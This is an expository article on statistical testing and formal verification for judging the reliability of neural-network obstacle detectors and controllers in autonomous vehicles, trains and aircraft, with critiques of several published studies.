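Suppose the detector misses obstacles only in fog at dusk. These conditions make up 1 in 1,000 encounters, and the detector misses 1 in 10 obstacles in them, so its overall miss rate is 1 in 10,000. The engineers simulate fog at dusk in half their runs and correct for this oversampling by giving each miss a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. About 5% of all runs end in a miss, so the estimate averages 0.05 × 0.002 = 0.0001, which matches the true miss rate. A relative standard error of 10% takes about 1,900 runs with this method, compared with a million without oversampling.

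The method can produce badly wrong estimates if the engineers overlook a condition. Suppose the detector has the same weakness in low sun, which also makes up 1 encounter in 1,000 in operation but only 1 in 100,000 under q. The true miss rate is now 2 in 10,000. There is a 99.8% chance that 1,900 runs will include no miss in low sun, in which case the engineers will report about half the true rate, with a misleadingly small standard error. In the remaining 0.2% of cases, a single miss in low sun has a weight of 100 and raises the estimate to over 5%. The estimator is still right on average because these rare, large overestimates offset the usual underestimates.

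Engineers can partly automate the search for a good q. The cross-entropy method starts with a trial distribution and repeatedly shifts it towards the runs that came closest to failure. Salako and Muhammad (2026) mention its use in testing autonomous vehicles in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*. A related method, multilevel splitting, breaks a rare failure into a series of more common steps. The computer keeps the 10% of runs that came closest to failure, generates new runs from them, and repeats. If failure takes four such steps, its probability is about 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000. All these methods estimate the miss rate in the simulator, which equals the rate on the road only if the simulator reproduces whatever makes the detector fail.

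### Conservative Bayesian inference

Engineers can also shorten a test by using what they already believe about the detector. In Bayesian inference, an assessor first states how plausible each possible miss rate is, in a distribution called the prior, and then updates it with the test results. But hardly anyone can justify a complete prior, and when a test produces few or no failures, details that the assessor chose for convenience may determine the conclusion.

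Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop, Littlewood and colleagues introduced in 2011, requires only a partial belief. In the version by Zhao and colleagues, the assessor states a probability θ that the failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal ε. Many priors are consistent with this. The method finds the one that gives the lowest confidence in the claim after the test. For a claim that the rate is at most p, with ε below p and no failures in n encounters, this lowest confidence is

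θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

The worst prior assigns a good detector a rate of exactly ε, the highest that still meets the goal, and a bad detector a rate just above p, the lowest that violates the claim. This makes the two as hard to tell apart as the assessor's belief allows.

If the goal for the delivery vehicle is 1 miss in 100,000 encounters and the claim is 1 in 10,000, an assessor who starts out 90% confident that the vehicle meets the goal needs about 8,300 encounters without a miss to reach 95% confidence in the claim. An assessor who starts out 50% confident needs about 32,700, and one who starts out 10% confident needs about 57,100. Zhao and colleagues report a similar spread for the claim that autonomous vehicles have no more fatalities per mile than human drivers. An ordinary zero-failure test requires 275 million miles, while their method requires 69 million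 with strong prior belief and 476 million with weak prior belief.

The saving comes entirely from the prior belief. An assessor who is already more than 95% confident in the goal doesn't need to test at all. Two assessors who disagree about the detector will therefore now disagree about θ. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the prior belief on simulation, verification and the record of similar systems. Their most convincing example is a simple safety subsystem, without machine learning, that can stop the vehicle and that engineers can verify by conventional methods. Such a subsystem could justify confidence in the whole vehicle, but not in its learned detector. For networks, *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) proposes drawing the belief from evidence about each stage of development, including proofs of robustness.

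A single failure can add far more encounters to the required total under this method than in an ordinary test. Suppose the detector misses one obstacle. The assessor was again 90% confident beforehand that the detector met the goal, but also believes that no detector could miss fewer than 1 obstacle in a million. The claim now requires about 54,000 encounters instead of 8,300, or about 123,000 if the assessor sets the floor at 1 in a billion. The total rises because, in the worst prior, a good detector is now almost perfect, and an almost perfect detector would hardly ever have produced the miss. An ordinary test with one miss requires about 47,400 encounters.

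When a system is retrained, the assessor must decide how much of the old evidence still counts. In an example by Zhao and colleagues, version A of a vehicle has completed 69 million miles without a fatality. If the assessor is certain that version B is no worse, all of those miles count for B. At 99% certainty, B needs 19 million miles of its own. At 80%, it needs 170 million. That is more than A needed, because the strong belief that the engineering goal was met applied only to A.

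Salako and Muhammad have since shown that a conservative claim can be too optimistic if the failure log leaves out the type of failure. They consider a monitor that can fail by intervening needlessly in a car's planned movement or by not intervening when it should. If the log records one failure without its type, confidence drops, but enough later successes restore it. If the log records that the failure was a needless intervention, the result can be much worse. Unless the assessor can justify a minimum probability for each type of failure, the worst prior includes a good monitor that never intervenes needlessly. Such a monitor could not have produced the failure, so confidence in the claim falls to zero, and no number of later successes can restore it. The less detailed log allows more confidence only because it leaves out evidence. A delivery company that recorded misses and false alarms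 together as "detector errors" would have the same problem.

These calculations also assume that encounters are independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the method to encounters that may be correlated, and finds that observed failures can allow confidence in a claim to approach certainty. A plausible explanation for this counterintuitive result is that a record without failures might come from a long series of similar, easy encounters, while a record with a few scattered failures is harder to explain that way.

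### Cells weighted by the operational profile

The methods so far record only whether the detector was right on each encounter. Dong and colleagues also use its responses to slightly altered inputs. Their reliability model divides the space of possible inputs into small cells and adds up

λ = Σ Op_i · λ_i

Here Op_i is the probability that an input encountered in operation falls in cell i, and λ_i is the probability that the classifier is wrong on a random input from that cell.

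Dong and colleagues demonstrate the model on a challenge from the train manufacturer Siemens Mobility, in which a classifier assigns points in a square to one of two classes. They derive a cell width of 0.004 from the minimum distance between differently labelled points in the data, which divides the square into 250 × 250 cells. They estimate Op_i by spreading each data point into a small smooth hump and adding up the humps. To estimate λ_i, they draw random points from the cell and count how many the classifier misclassifies. They apply the same procedure to two more artificial data sets.

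| Data set | Error on test data | Average over cells, unweighted | Estimate of λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens challenge | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Sparse artificial data | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Dense artificial data | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |

In the Siemens challenge, errors cluster near the boundary between the classes, where inputs are common, so the weights raise the estimate of λ above the unweighted average, as intended. But the estimate is still much lower than the error on the test data. This gap more likely comes from how Dong and colleagues label cells that contain no data than from the classifier being robust, which is what they infer from the low average. They give each such cell the label the classifier predicts most often there, so a cell in which the classifier is consistently wrong counts as almost free of errors. This would also explain why the gap is about tenfold for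 the sparse data, which leave more cells empty, and only about 1.5-fold for the dense data.

The 97.5% upper bound for the Siemens challenge is also suspiciously tight, at 0.4899% for an estimate of 0.4891%. It matches the published formula only if the column labelled variance contains standard deviations. If the column does contain variances, the bound should be about 0.9%, which is still half the test error.

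The model makes seven assumptions:

- Inputs with different correct labels lie at least a certain distance apart, and engineers can estimate this distance from existing data.
- The data set represents the operational profile.
- All inputs in a sufficiently small cell have the same correct label.
- The classifier does better than random guessing in every cell.
- All inputs within a cell are equally likely.
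- The estimates of Op_i and λ_i are independent of each other and across cells.
- For images, where engineers can test only a sample of cells, the choice of cells is the main source of uncertainty.

Dong and colleagues admit that independence is hard to justify, and that the assumption about guessing is strong if the classifier performs very badly in some regions. Those regions matter most for safety. The assumed minimum distance is also doubtful for obstacle detection. When a pedestrian gradually disappears behind a van, there is no gap between the last image that shows her and the first that doesn't.

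For images, the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Dong and colleagues therefore compress each image into a few numbers, estimate the operational profile from those, and test a random sample of cells around real images. In a simulation, an underwater robot had to recognize six objects, such as a pipe and an oil barrel. The estimates stabilized as they sampled more cells, and training on deliberately perturbed images lowered the estimated error probability. On a real ground robot that recognized five traffic signs, the same kind of training reduced average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81, and Dong and colleagues warn that such a large loss of accuracy can reduce reliability. The estimate's response to changes in the network is encouraging, but a match between the estimate and the failures counted in later operation would be stronger evidence.

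### Obstacle detection on driverless freight trains

*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) calculates a failure rate for the design of a complete detection system for driverless freight trains, which travel at up to 120 km/h on open railway lines. The dangerous failure is a report of "no obstacle" when there is one, and the tolerable rate is one per 10 million hours.

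Each detection module has two channels, one using conventional image processing and the other a neural network. The module reports an obstacle if either channel does. The train has three such modules and brakes as soon as they disagree, so it is in danger only if all six channels miss the same obstacle.

Gleirscher and colleagues first propose a way to estimate the network's residual classification error, the chance that it still misses obstacles after training. They group the images that the network classifies as obstacles, so that any image in a group can change gradually into any other without changing the network's output. They then draw random images from a large collection of real obstacles until every group has appeared at least once. This is the coupon collector's problem, named after someone who buys packets until they own every coupon in a set. If group i has probability p_i, the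 expected number of draws is

E(X) = ∫ [1 − Π(1 − e^(−p_i·x))] dx, integrated from x = 0 to infinity

With 100 equally common groups, it takes about 519 random draws on average to see every group at least once. To check for a type of obstacle that the network always misses, testers treat it as one more group, with a small probability p_u, and extend the test until this group would almost certainly have appeared. If it has not, they conclude with a stated confidence that no such type exists. Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023), in *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, develop this into a test that gives the residual error and an upper confidence limit. They argue that the test has to use the network's internal structure, because otherwise nobody can justify the claim that it covered the whole network.

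Gleirscher and colleagues propose the groups because counting errors alone would take too many images. But if an unknown type of obstacle appears in a random draw with probability p_u, the zero-failure formula shows that it takes about 3/p_u draws to have a 95% chance of seeing one. The groups help check which known variations a test has covered, but they don't make an unknown type appear sooner.

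The failure-rate calculation does not use a residual error measured in this way. Gleirscher and colleagues judge from published reports that neither kind of channel currently misses less than 2% of obstacles, and assume 4% for each. The rest is multiplication. Both channels of a module miss an obstacle with probability 0.04² = 0.0016, and all three modules with probability 0.0016³, or about 4 in a billion. With two obstacles or periods of degraded camera data a day, the dangerous failure rate is

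(2/24) × 0.0016³ ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour

This is about 290 times better than the tolerable rate. (The paper gives 6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour for a single module, but its own figures work out to 1.3 × 10⁻⁴. This does not affect the final result.) The redundancy also increases false alarms. If each channel independently reported a false obstacle in 1 of 1,000 checks, the six channels together would stop the train in about 6 of 1,000.

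### Whether the channels fail independently

This result depends almost entirely on the assumption that the channels fail independently. If all six channels always missed the same obstacles, the system would miss 4% of them, nearly ten million times the calculated rate.

Even a modest overlap breaks the limit. Suppose 5% of obstacles are difficult to detect, for example dark obstacles in poor light, and each channel misses half of these. If each channel's overall miss rate is still 4%, it misses about 1.6% of the other obstacles. Even if the channels fail independently within each kind of obstacle, all six miss a difficult one with probability 0.5⁶, or 1 in 64. The system then misses about 8 obstacles in 10,000, and the dangerous failure rate is 6.5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, 650 times the tolerable rate.

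This kind of overlap is likely. Zhao, Banks and colleagues warn that a hard demand tends to make both channels of a redundant system fail, and Littlewood's evidence on separately written programs supports this. All six channels on the train also rely on cameras, and Gleirscher and colleagues recognize that fog, snow or sand can affect every camera at once. They expect at least one channel to detect this and raise an error, because the images would look identical or like noise. This is reasonable for dense fog, but thin fog might hide a distant obstacle while leaving the image looking normal.

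Gleirscher and colleagues propose to check the two channels' independence with explanation pictures. For each test image, an algorithm finds the pixels that were essential to each channel's classification. A chi-squared test, a standard test for association, then checks whether the two sets of pixels are related. If they are, the engineers retrain the network or change its structure. If not, Gleirscher and colleagues conclude that the two channels miss obstacles independently.

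This conclusion does not follow, because the test examines which pixels the channels use, while the calculation depends on how often they fail together. Two channels could use different parts of a dark lorry and both miss it because it is dark. They could also use the same pixels and fail on different images. A test may also find no association because it had too little data.

A more direct check is to count how often two channels miss the same obstacle. If each misses 4% of obstacles and their misses are independent, both should miss about 16 in 10,000. In the example with difficult obstacles, both would miss about 127, a difference too large to overlook. The same approach is impractical for all six channels. If a train meets two obstacles a day, the system can miss at most 1.2 in a million and stay within the tolerable rate. Demonstrating this directly with 95% confidence would take about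 2.5 million obstacles without a joint miss, or more than 3,000 years of operation for one train.

Operating experience with driverless trains on open lines is still very limited. Europe's Rail's *D38.4* (2026) reports 49 autonomous runs between June and September 2025 on the Dutch line between Hengelo and Enschede. The train detected signals and obstacles with stereo cameras and a laser scanner, and a control centre in Utrecht could take over remotely. Even if none of the 49 runs had included a dangerous failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the probability of such a failure would be about 6% per run. *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (Zeller and Schnitzer, 2025), a case study of a driverless regional train, still describes linking machine-learning methods to the requirements as a new challenge.

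### Tests that look for faults

Engineers can use the same simulator to estimate a failure rate, which Dong and colleagues call assessment testing, or to look for faults, which they call debug testing. The two differ in how engineers choose the test cases.

In a scenario search, a program varies conditions such as a pedestrian's speed and the angle of the sun. After each run it moves towards the settings in which the detector was slowest to respond. If 40 of 1,000 runs end in a miss, engineers can't conclude that the detector misses 4% of obstacles, because the search favours conditions that cause misses. It is still a much better way to find faults than random testing. If the miss rate were 1 in 10,000, 1,000 random runs would have about a 10% chance of producing even one miss. The engineers can also use the faults to design the distribution q for importance sampling, as long as they then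 draw new encounters from it. Salako and Muhammad cite a call for scenario-based tests to have a firmer statistical basis, including rules for when to stop and how to estimate the remaining risk.

Other fault-finding tests alter existing images. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu et al., 2022) requires that a change to an image not affect a network's decision if it does not affect a person's. Experiments with about 2,000 participants measured how much of each change, such as blurring, people tolerate. Tests against these requirements revealed weaknesses in existing classifiers that other methods had not found. The requirements partly make up for the missing specification, because we can require a detector to still find a pedestrian in a slightly blurred image without defining what a pedestrian is. But as with SMIRK's grid of scenarios, the share of altered images that a network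 gets wrong is not a failure rate.

Some researchers have tried to measure how thorough such tests are with neuron coverage, the share of a network's units that at least one test image activates above a threshold. The idea comes from conventional software testing, where engineers check that their tests run every part of a program. Gleirscher and colleagues recommend a more elaborate coverage measure for finding pairs of similar images that the network classifies differently, so that developers can correct these errors before starting the expensive statistical tests.

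However, coverage is a poor measure of test quality. Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, generated test images designed to raise neuron coverage. Higher coverage led to fewer detected defects and less natural images, and it biased the network's predictions towards particular classes. A simpler objection is that activating a unit does not show that the network used it correctly. Recordings from painted crossings might activate every unit in the delivery vehicle's detector without including anyone who crosses elsewhere.

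When a search finds a fault, the developers usually add similar images to the training data. The retrained detector will then probably pass those cases, so they are of little use for estimating its miss rate.

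## The case for formal proof

Random tests and fault searches don't establish how a network behaves on inputs that nobody has tried. Supporters of formal verification want to rule out failures on those inputs too, by proving a property for a whole set of inputs. Within that set there is no sampling error, and it doesn't matter how rarely a bad input would turn up.

Such a set can be far too large to test. A computer stores a 32-by-32-pixel colour image as 3,072 numbers from 0 to 255. If each number may rise by 1, fall by 1 or stay the same, there are up to 3^3072 possible images, a number with 1,466 digits. A person would see no difference between them. A verifier, a program that searches for proofs, can sometimes prove a claim about all of them in under two minutes.

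### The question for the verifier

Verifiers work best on networks built from two simple steps. A linear step multiplies the incoming numbers by weights and adds constants. A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, then replaces a negative result with zero, which is the function max(0, x). Layer i of a ReLU network computes

V_i = max(0, W_i · V_(i−1) + B_i)

Here V_(i−1) holds the outputs of the previous layer, W_i the weights and B_i the constants. The last layer usually omits the ReLU.

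For a network f, a set X of inputs and a set Y of forbidden outputs, the verification question is whether

f(x) ∉ Y for every x in X

The verifier may find a proof, find a counterexample (an input in X with a forbidden output), or run out of time.

For image classifiers, researchers mostly ask about local robustness. This property concerns a single image x₀ with the correct class c, and requires that no small change to the image alters the network's answer:

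f_c(x) > f_k(x) for every other class k and every x with |x_j − x₀_j| ≤ ε for all j

Here f_c and f_k are the class scores, and j indexes the pixel values. The limit ε is often only 1 or 2 of the 255 brightness levels, so a proof for one photograph of a cyclist provides no information about the next.

### A small network by hand

The simplest proof method carries intervals through the network. Take a network with one input and two ReLUs,

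h = max(0, 2x − 1), g = max(0, 1 − 2x), y = 1 − h − g

and suppose that y has to stay above 0.7 for every x between 0.4 and 0.6. In this range 2x − 1 lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so h lies between 0 and 0.2. The same holds for g. In the worst case, y is 1 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.6. The method has proved that y ≥ 0.6, which is too weak.

The true minimum is 0.8, so the property does hold. The method loses precision because h reaches 0.2 only at x = 0.6, where g is 0, and g reaches 0.2 only at x = 0.4, where h is 0. The calculation treats the intervals for h and g as independent, even though both depend on the same x, so it allows both to reach their maximum at once.

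Splitting the range at x = 0.5 removes the slack. From 0.4 to 0.5, h is always 0 and g is at most 0.2, so y ≥ 0.8. From 0.5 to 0.6, g is always 0 and h is at most 0.2, so again y ≥ 0.8.

Better methods keep track of x by bounding each ReLU with a straight line instead of a constant. If the input z of a ReLU ranges from l to u, with l below zero and u above it, then

max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

For the small network, this gives h ≤ x − 0.4 and g ≤ 0.6 − x. Adding these bounds cancels x, so h + g ≤ 0.2 and y ≥ 0.8 without any splitting. In deeper networks, the straight lines usually leave some slack too, and it accumulates from layer to layer.

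### Exact solvers and branching

An exact solver considers the two states of each ReLU separately. An active ReLU passes its input on, and an inactive one outputs zero. Once the solver fixes every ReLU's state, the network becomes a linear function, and the standard simplex method can settle the question. But n ReLUs have 2^n combinations of states. The small network has four, and a network with 300 ReLUs has about 2 × 10^90.

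*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that verifying properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. The paper's solver avoids most combinations of ReLU states by postponing the split of each ReLU into its two states. It treats each ReLU's input and output as separate variables, lets them temporarily violate the rule max(0, x), and repairs the violations one at a time. It splits a ReLU only if the repairs don't resolve the violation, and many never need a split.

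*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that the most successful tools today combine straight-line bounds with branching. Such a tool first calculates bounds for the whole input set. If these are too weak for a proof, it splits the input range or the state of one ReLU, recalculates the bounds for each part, and continues until it has proved every part or found a counterexample. The winner, α,β-CROWN, also tightens its bounds by gradient ascent and by using the assumption behind each split.

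### From ACAS Xu to the 2026 competition

The Reluplex experiments used an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers had compressed a large table of turn advisories about a thousandfold into 45 small networks. Each network has 300 ReLUs, takes five numbers, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft, and scores five advisories, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. Among other properties, Reluplex proved that the advice is always "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away. Earlier specialized tools had verified only very small networks, such as ones with a single layer of 10 to 20 units.

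Some of the original ACAS Xu runs took days, and some never finished. In the 2026 competition, three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem, producing 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples.

α,β-CROWN answered 3,164 of the main track's 3,373 questions, or 94%. Without the 1,080 questions about tiny sentence classifiers, the share is 91%. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 16 sets of questions in the previous year's main track. The 2026 main track had 24, so the solved shares from the two years are not directly comparable. The table gives the winner's results on six of the 2026 sets.

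| Networks | Parameters | Input values | Time limit per question | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 20 s | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | 480 s | 0 | 36 | 9 |
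| Classifiers for 100 kinds of object | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG-16, a large image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 min on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of parameters is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify. The largest network posed no difficulty, although some of its 18 questions allow only a single pixel to change. For the much smaller transformers, which use the attention mechanism common in current driving models, 77 of 200 questions remained unresolved. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) described verifiers as limited in either the number of units they could handle or the number of input values that could change. Both limits have since loosened, but even the best tool can still fail on a difficult architecture.

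The traffic-sign results show that a failed proof can be useful. Two of the three networks classified 95–96% of German test signs correctly. No tool proved any robustness property for any of the three, but α,β-CROWN found altered images that changed the network's classification for 36 of the 45 questions. Each counterexample is a specific fault that the developers can inspect and reproduce.

The set closest to the delivery vehicle's detector uses a simplified version of YOLO, an object detector. The property requires that the detector still find the same object with at least one box after any small change to the image. The winner proved this in 66 of 72 cases, but the images are only 52 × 52 pixels. A full high-definition camera image has more than 700 times as many pixels.

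Local proofs can also be used to calculate certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which a verifier has proved local robustness. One competition set uses networks that its proposer trained to make such proofs easier. One of these networks correctly classified 83.5% of small photographs of ten kinds of object, and its certified accuracy for changes of up to 2 brightness levels was 66.0%. A similar network trained for changes of up to 8 levels classified only 57.2% correctly, with a certified accuracy of 35.5%. Even if the tests were otherwise comparable, error rates of at least 16.5% on unchanged images would rule these networks out for the delivery vehicle. Certified accuracy also depends on which photographs are in the test set, so it has the usual sampling problems.

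A proof's reliability depends on the software that produced it. In one competition between verification tools, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organizers counted as incorrect or as lacking a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer. Of the 1,135 in total, 955 came from one early-stage tool with a bug in how it wrote out its counterexamples. False proofs are harder to detect than false counterexamples. The organizers can check a supposed counterexample by running the network on it, but to refute a supposed proof, someone has to find a real counterexample.

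ACT, which came tenth overall, reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions, while the winner proved only 123. This may be a real advance, but the designers of that set had removed most images with known counterexamples, so a false proof could easily go undetected. A better safeguard would be to require tools to output their proofs so that a separate program could check them, which Ladner and colleagues name as a long-term goal.

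### Proofs about a moving aircraft

Proofs about single advisories do not show that an aircraft will avoid a collision, because ACAS Xu issues a new advisory every second and safety depends on where the whole sequence takes the aircraft. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) therefore analyses the closed loop, in which each advisory changes the aircraft's path and the new situation becomes the next input.

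They started from near-collisions, with the aircraft at the same height and less than 500 feet apart, and calculated backwards, second by second, which earlier situations could have led there. To make this manageable, they rounded the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings to a grid before giving them to the networks. They also assumed perfect sensors, an intruder that flies straight, and an aircraft that follows every advisory immediately. Even under these favourable conditions, they found cases where the original networks, without rounding, led to collisions. They could prove the rounded system safe with tighter limits on the aircraft's own speed.

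ACAS Xu takes a few numbers as input. When a system uses a camera, its control loop also includes the step from the aircraft's position to an image. *NNLander-VeriF* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2022) identifies the lack of a mathematical model for this step as a central challenge.

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, used a second neural network as this model. In their study, a light aircraft taxis along a runway in a flight simulator at 5 metres per second. From the images of a camera on the right wing, a network estimates the aircraft's distance p from the centreline and its heading error θ, the angle between its heading and the runway. A fixed rule then sets the steering angle:

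φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ

To replace the camera, they trained a generator, a network that produces images, on 10,000 simulator images from known positions. They trained it against a second network that classified images as generated or simulated, until the two kinds were hard to distinguish. Most verifiers could not handle the generator, so they trained a simpler ReLU network to imitate it. The simpler network's inputs are p, θ and two numbers that represent other variation, such as whether a dash of the centreline is visible. Joining it to the perception network produces a single network with four inputs.

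They divided the range of p and the range of θ into 128 parts each, which makes 16,384 cells. For every cell, a verifier calculated the smallest and largest steering angles that any generated image could produce. The equations of motion

p → p + v·Δt·sin θ, θ → θ + (v/L)·Δt·tan φ

then gave all the cells that the aircraft could reach in the next time step Δt. Here v is its speed and L the distance between its front and back wheels. The runway ends 10 metres from the centreline. By tracing back from the cells beyond this limit, they found every cell from which the aircraft might leave the runway. From the others it cannot leave, and these include every position across the runway as long as the heading error is reasonably small. A calculation forwards in time showed that an aircraft that starts on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees reaches a small region near the centreline within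 16 seconds and stays there.

The proof covers only images that the generator can produce. Katz and colleagues therefore used the verifier to find the closest generated image to each of the 10,000 training images. They consider exact matches unlikely, so the proof probably doesn't cover even the training images, although most have a close substitute. They also relied on visual inspection to choose the generator. They rejected one version, whose images showed only the gaps between the centreline dashes, after looking at its images and measuring their distances from the training images. After the first verification results, they excluded the edges of the range for the two extra numbers, where the generator often produced distorted images. These choices are reasonable, but they make the set of images in the proof depend partly on what looked realistic to people.

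The study also simplified the task considerably. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) notes that the original images were 200 × 360 pixels and in colour, while the verified network uses 8 × 16 grey pixels. Staying within 10 metres of the centreline is also a weak requirement, since Boeing's main requirement for its own taxiing network, TaxiNet, was 1.5 metres. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) examined TaxiNet in 30-second simulated runs, which are closer to the real task but cover only the conditions tested.

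The taxiing network is now easy to verify. In the 2026 competition, nine tools solved all 60 problems in a set based on it. Modeling the camera accurately is harder. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) tests its image models on held-out images by comparing the position or distance that a perception network estimates from them with the true value. It does this for taxiing and emergency braking, and describes the latter as the benchmark that remains open.

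Verifiers can also produce explanation pictures. *VeriX* (2022) looks for a set of pixels that is sufficient for a network's output, meaning that small changes to all the other pixels cannot alter the output significantly. For an aircraft-taxiing network, these pixels lay mainly on the centreline. Unlike an ordinary saliency map, such a picture comes with a proof, but the proof covers only small changes to one image. Some researchers also hope that understanding a network's mechanism will make proofs easier.

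### Pedestrians and pixel values

The main objection to formal proof is that local proofs cover only small changes in brightness, which are not what makes a road dangerous. Dusk, rain and low sun change thousands of pixels by large amounts. Even a slight movement can exceed what a proof covers. A proof that allows changes of 2 brightness levels may no longer apply a tenth of a second later. If a pedestrian in a dark coat moves one pixel sideways in front of a pale wall, some pixels along the edge of her coat may change by 150 levels.

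The engineers would prefer to prove that the detector reports an obstacle in every image that contains a pedestrian within 30 metres. They would have to define those images with a formula over pixel values, and nobody knows how to write "is a pedestrian" as such a formula. Katz and colleagues faced the same problem of a missing specification even with an almost empty runway, where they would have had to define all images that "look like a runway".

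The difficulty is hard to avoid because, as Bensalem and colleagues point out, engineers use machine learning for exactly the tasks they cannot program directly. If engineers had a usable formula for "is a pedestrian", the vehicle could use it instead of the network. The objection rules out a complete proof of correct pedestrian detection for now, but supporters of verification can prove narrower claims in several ways.

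### Larger changes and generated images

One response is to replace arbitrary pixel changes with semantic perturbations, which are changes that mean something in the scene, such as fog or a turn of the camera. A crude formula for fog blends an image x₀ with a uniform grey image w:

x(t) = (1 − t)·x₀ + t·w, with t from 0 to 0.5

Some pixels may change by more than 100 brightness levels, but the verifier has to handle only one variable, t. Since the formula is linear in t, engineers can add it to the front of the network as another layer. A more realistic formula would also need the distance to each object, because fog hides distant objects more than near ones.

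Existing proofs of this kind can still cover very little. One set of competition questions tests whether an indoor image classifier gives the same answer when the camera moves, and the winner answered 99 of 100. But the movements are tiny, for example 0.01 millimetres forwards or backwards. A vehicle at 50 km/h covers that distance in less than a millionth of a second. The set describes each movement by the lowest and highest value of every pixel, which also allows many images that no camera movement could produce. A larger movement would add far more of these impossible images, which would soon make a proof fail.

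Generated images avoid this problem, since the verifier considers only images that the generator can produce. Another competition set uses a generator that draws a vehicle at a chosen distance ahead. Tools must prove or disprove that a second network's estimate of the distance stays close to the chosen value. In 21 cases, the best tools found 8 proofs and 12 counterexamples. The generator replaces the missing formula, because "a vehicle 20 metres ahead" is defined as the set of images it can produce for a distance of 20 metres. Engineers still have to test whether this set includes what the camera will record, and a later change in the surroundings (a distribution shift) could make the answer out of date.

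For simple scenes, engineers can calculate the images from geometry. *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (2026) applies geometric image models to estimating position and orientation from camera images. This approach works much better for runways, whose shape is known, than for pedestrians.

### Proofs that assume a bounded perception error

Engineers can also leave the images out of the proof and assume a limit on the perception error. Suppose the delivery vehicle travels at 50 km/h, needs 29 metres to stop, and receives ten distance estimates a second. It brakes when the estimated distance to an obstacle is 34 metres or less. If no estimate is wrong by more than 3 metres, the vehicle will brake no later than the first estimate it receives within 31 metres of the obstacle. It travels 1.4 metres between estimates, so it will still be at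 least 29.6 metres away at that moment and can stop in time.

This proof covers every stationary obstacle that the vehicle approaches from more than 31 metres away, and it needs no definition of a pedestrian. A learned controller makes the calculation harder, but it usually has few inputs. In the competition, two tools answered all 80 questions about the stability of a controller for a simplified drone. Three tools answered all 12 questions about safety conditions for control systems with two to six state variables. Those 12 answers cover every state within fixed limits, so they are a much stronger kind of result than robustness around a few images.

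The remaining risk is that the proof's assumption fails. A detector that misses a pedestrian provides no distance estimate, so the proof doesn't apply to that encounter. To show that such failures are rare enough, the engineers still need the 29,956 independent encounters of the ordinary test, and the assumption has to hold in all of them. From the proof, they know which errors to count and that an error of 2 metres is harmless.

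### From a proof to a failure probability

Proofs can also place a limit on the failure probability directly. Suppose a verifier has proved that a network is correct on every input in a set V. Failures can then occur only outside V, so

λ ≤ 1 − Op(V)

where Op(V) is the probability that an input encountered in operation belongs to V. For a limit of 1 failure in 10,000, Op(V) has to be at least 99.99%. This is conceivable for a controller with five inputs. For a camera, sets that allow changes of 2 brightness levels around known photographs would contain almost none of the images that the vehicle will encounter, and the limit would be close to 1.

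Bensalem and colleagues conclude that existing methods cannot provide the guarantees that safety-critical systems need, and propose aiming for provable statistical guarantees instead. For object detection, the specification would be a maximum error rate, as in the delivery vehicle's reliability statement. They also want a formal method for deriving guarantees for the whole system from those for the network, so that engineers could calculate what a detector's error rate implies for the vehicle.

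Some verification tools already include a statistical method. NNV, which came fifth in the 2026 competition, can use conformal prediction, a technique that uses sampled outputs to calculate a range that will contain a new output with a stated probability. This technique can handle larger networks and input sets than NNV's exact methods. However, the probability applies only if new inputs come from the same distribution as the sample, so the engineers again need to know the operational profile.

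## The case for a structured argument from several kinds of evidence

The proof that the delivery vehicle brakes in time depends on a test of its distance estimates. That test depends on records from the delivery routes, which show whether the encounters in the test resemble those in real deliveries. Many safety engineers conclude that no single kind of evidence can establish that a learned system is safe. They also want a written explanation of how the evidence fits together, so that people outside the project can check it and object to it.

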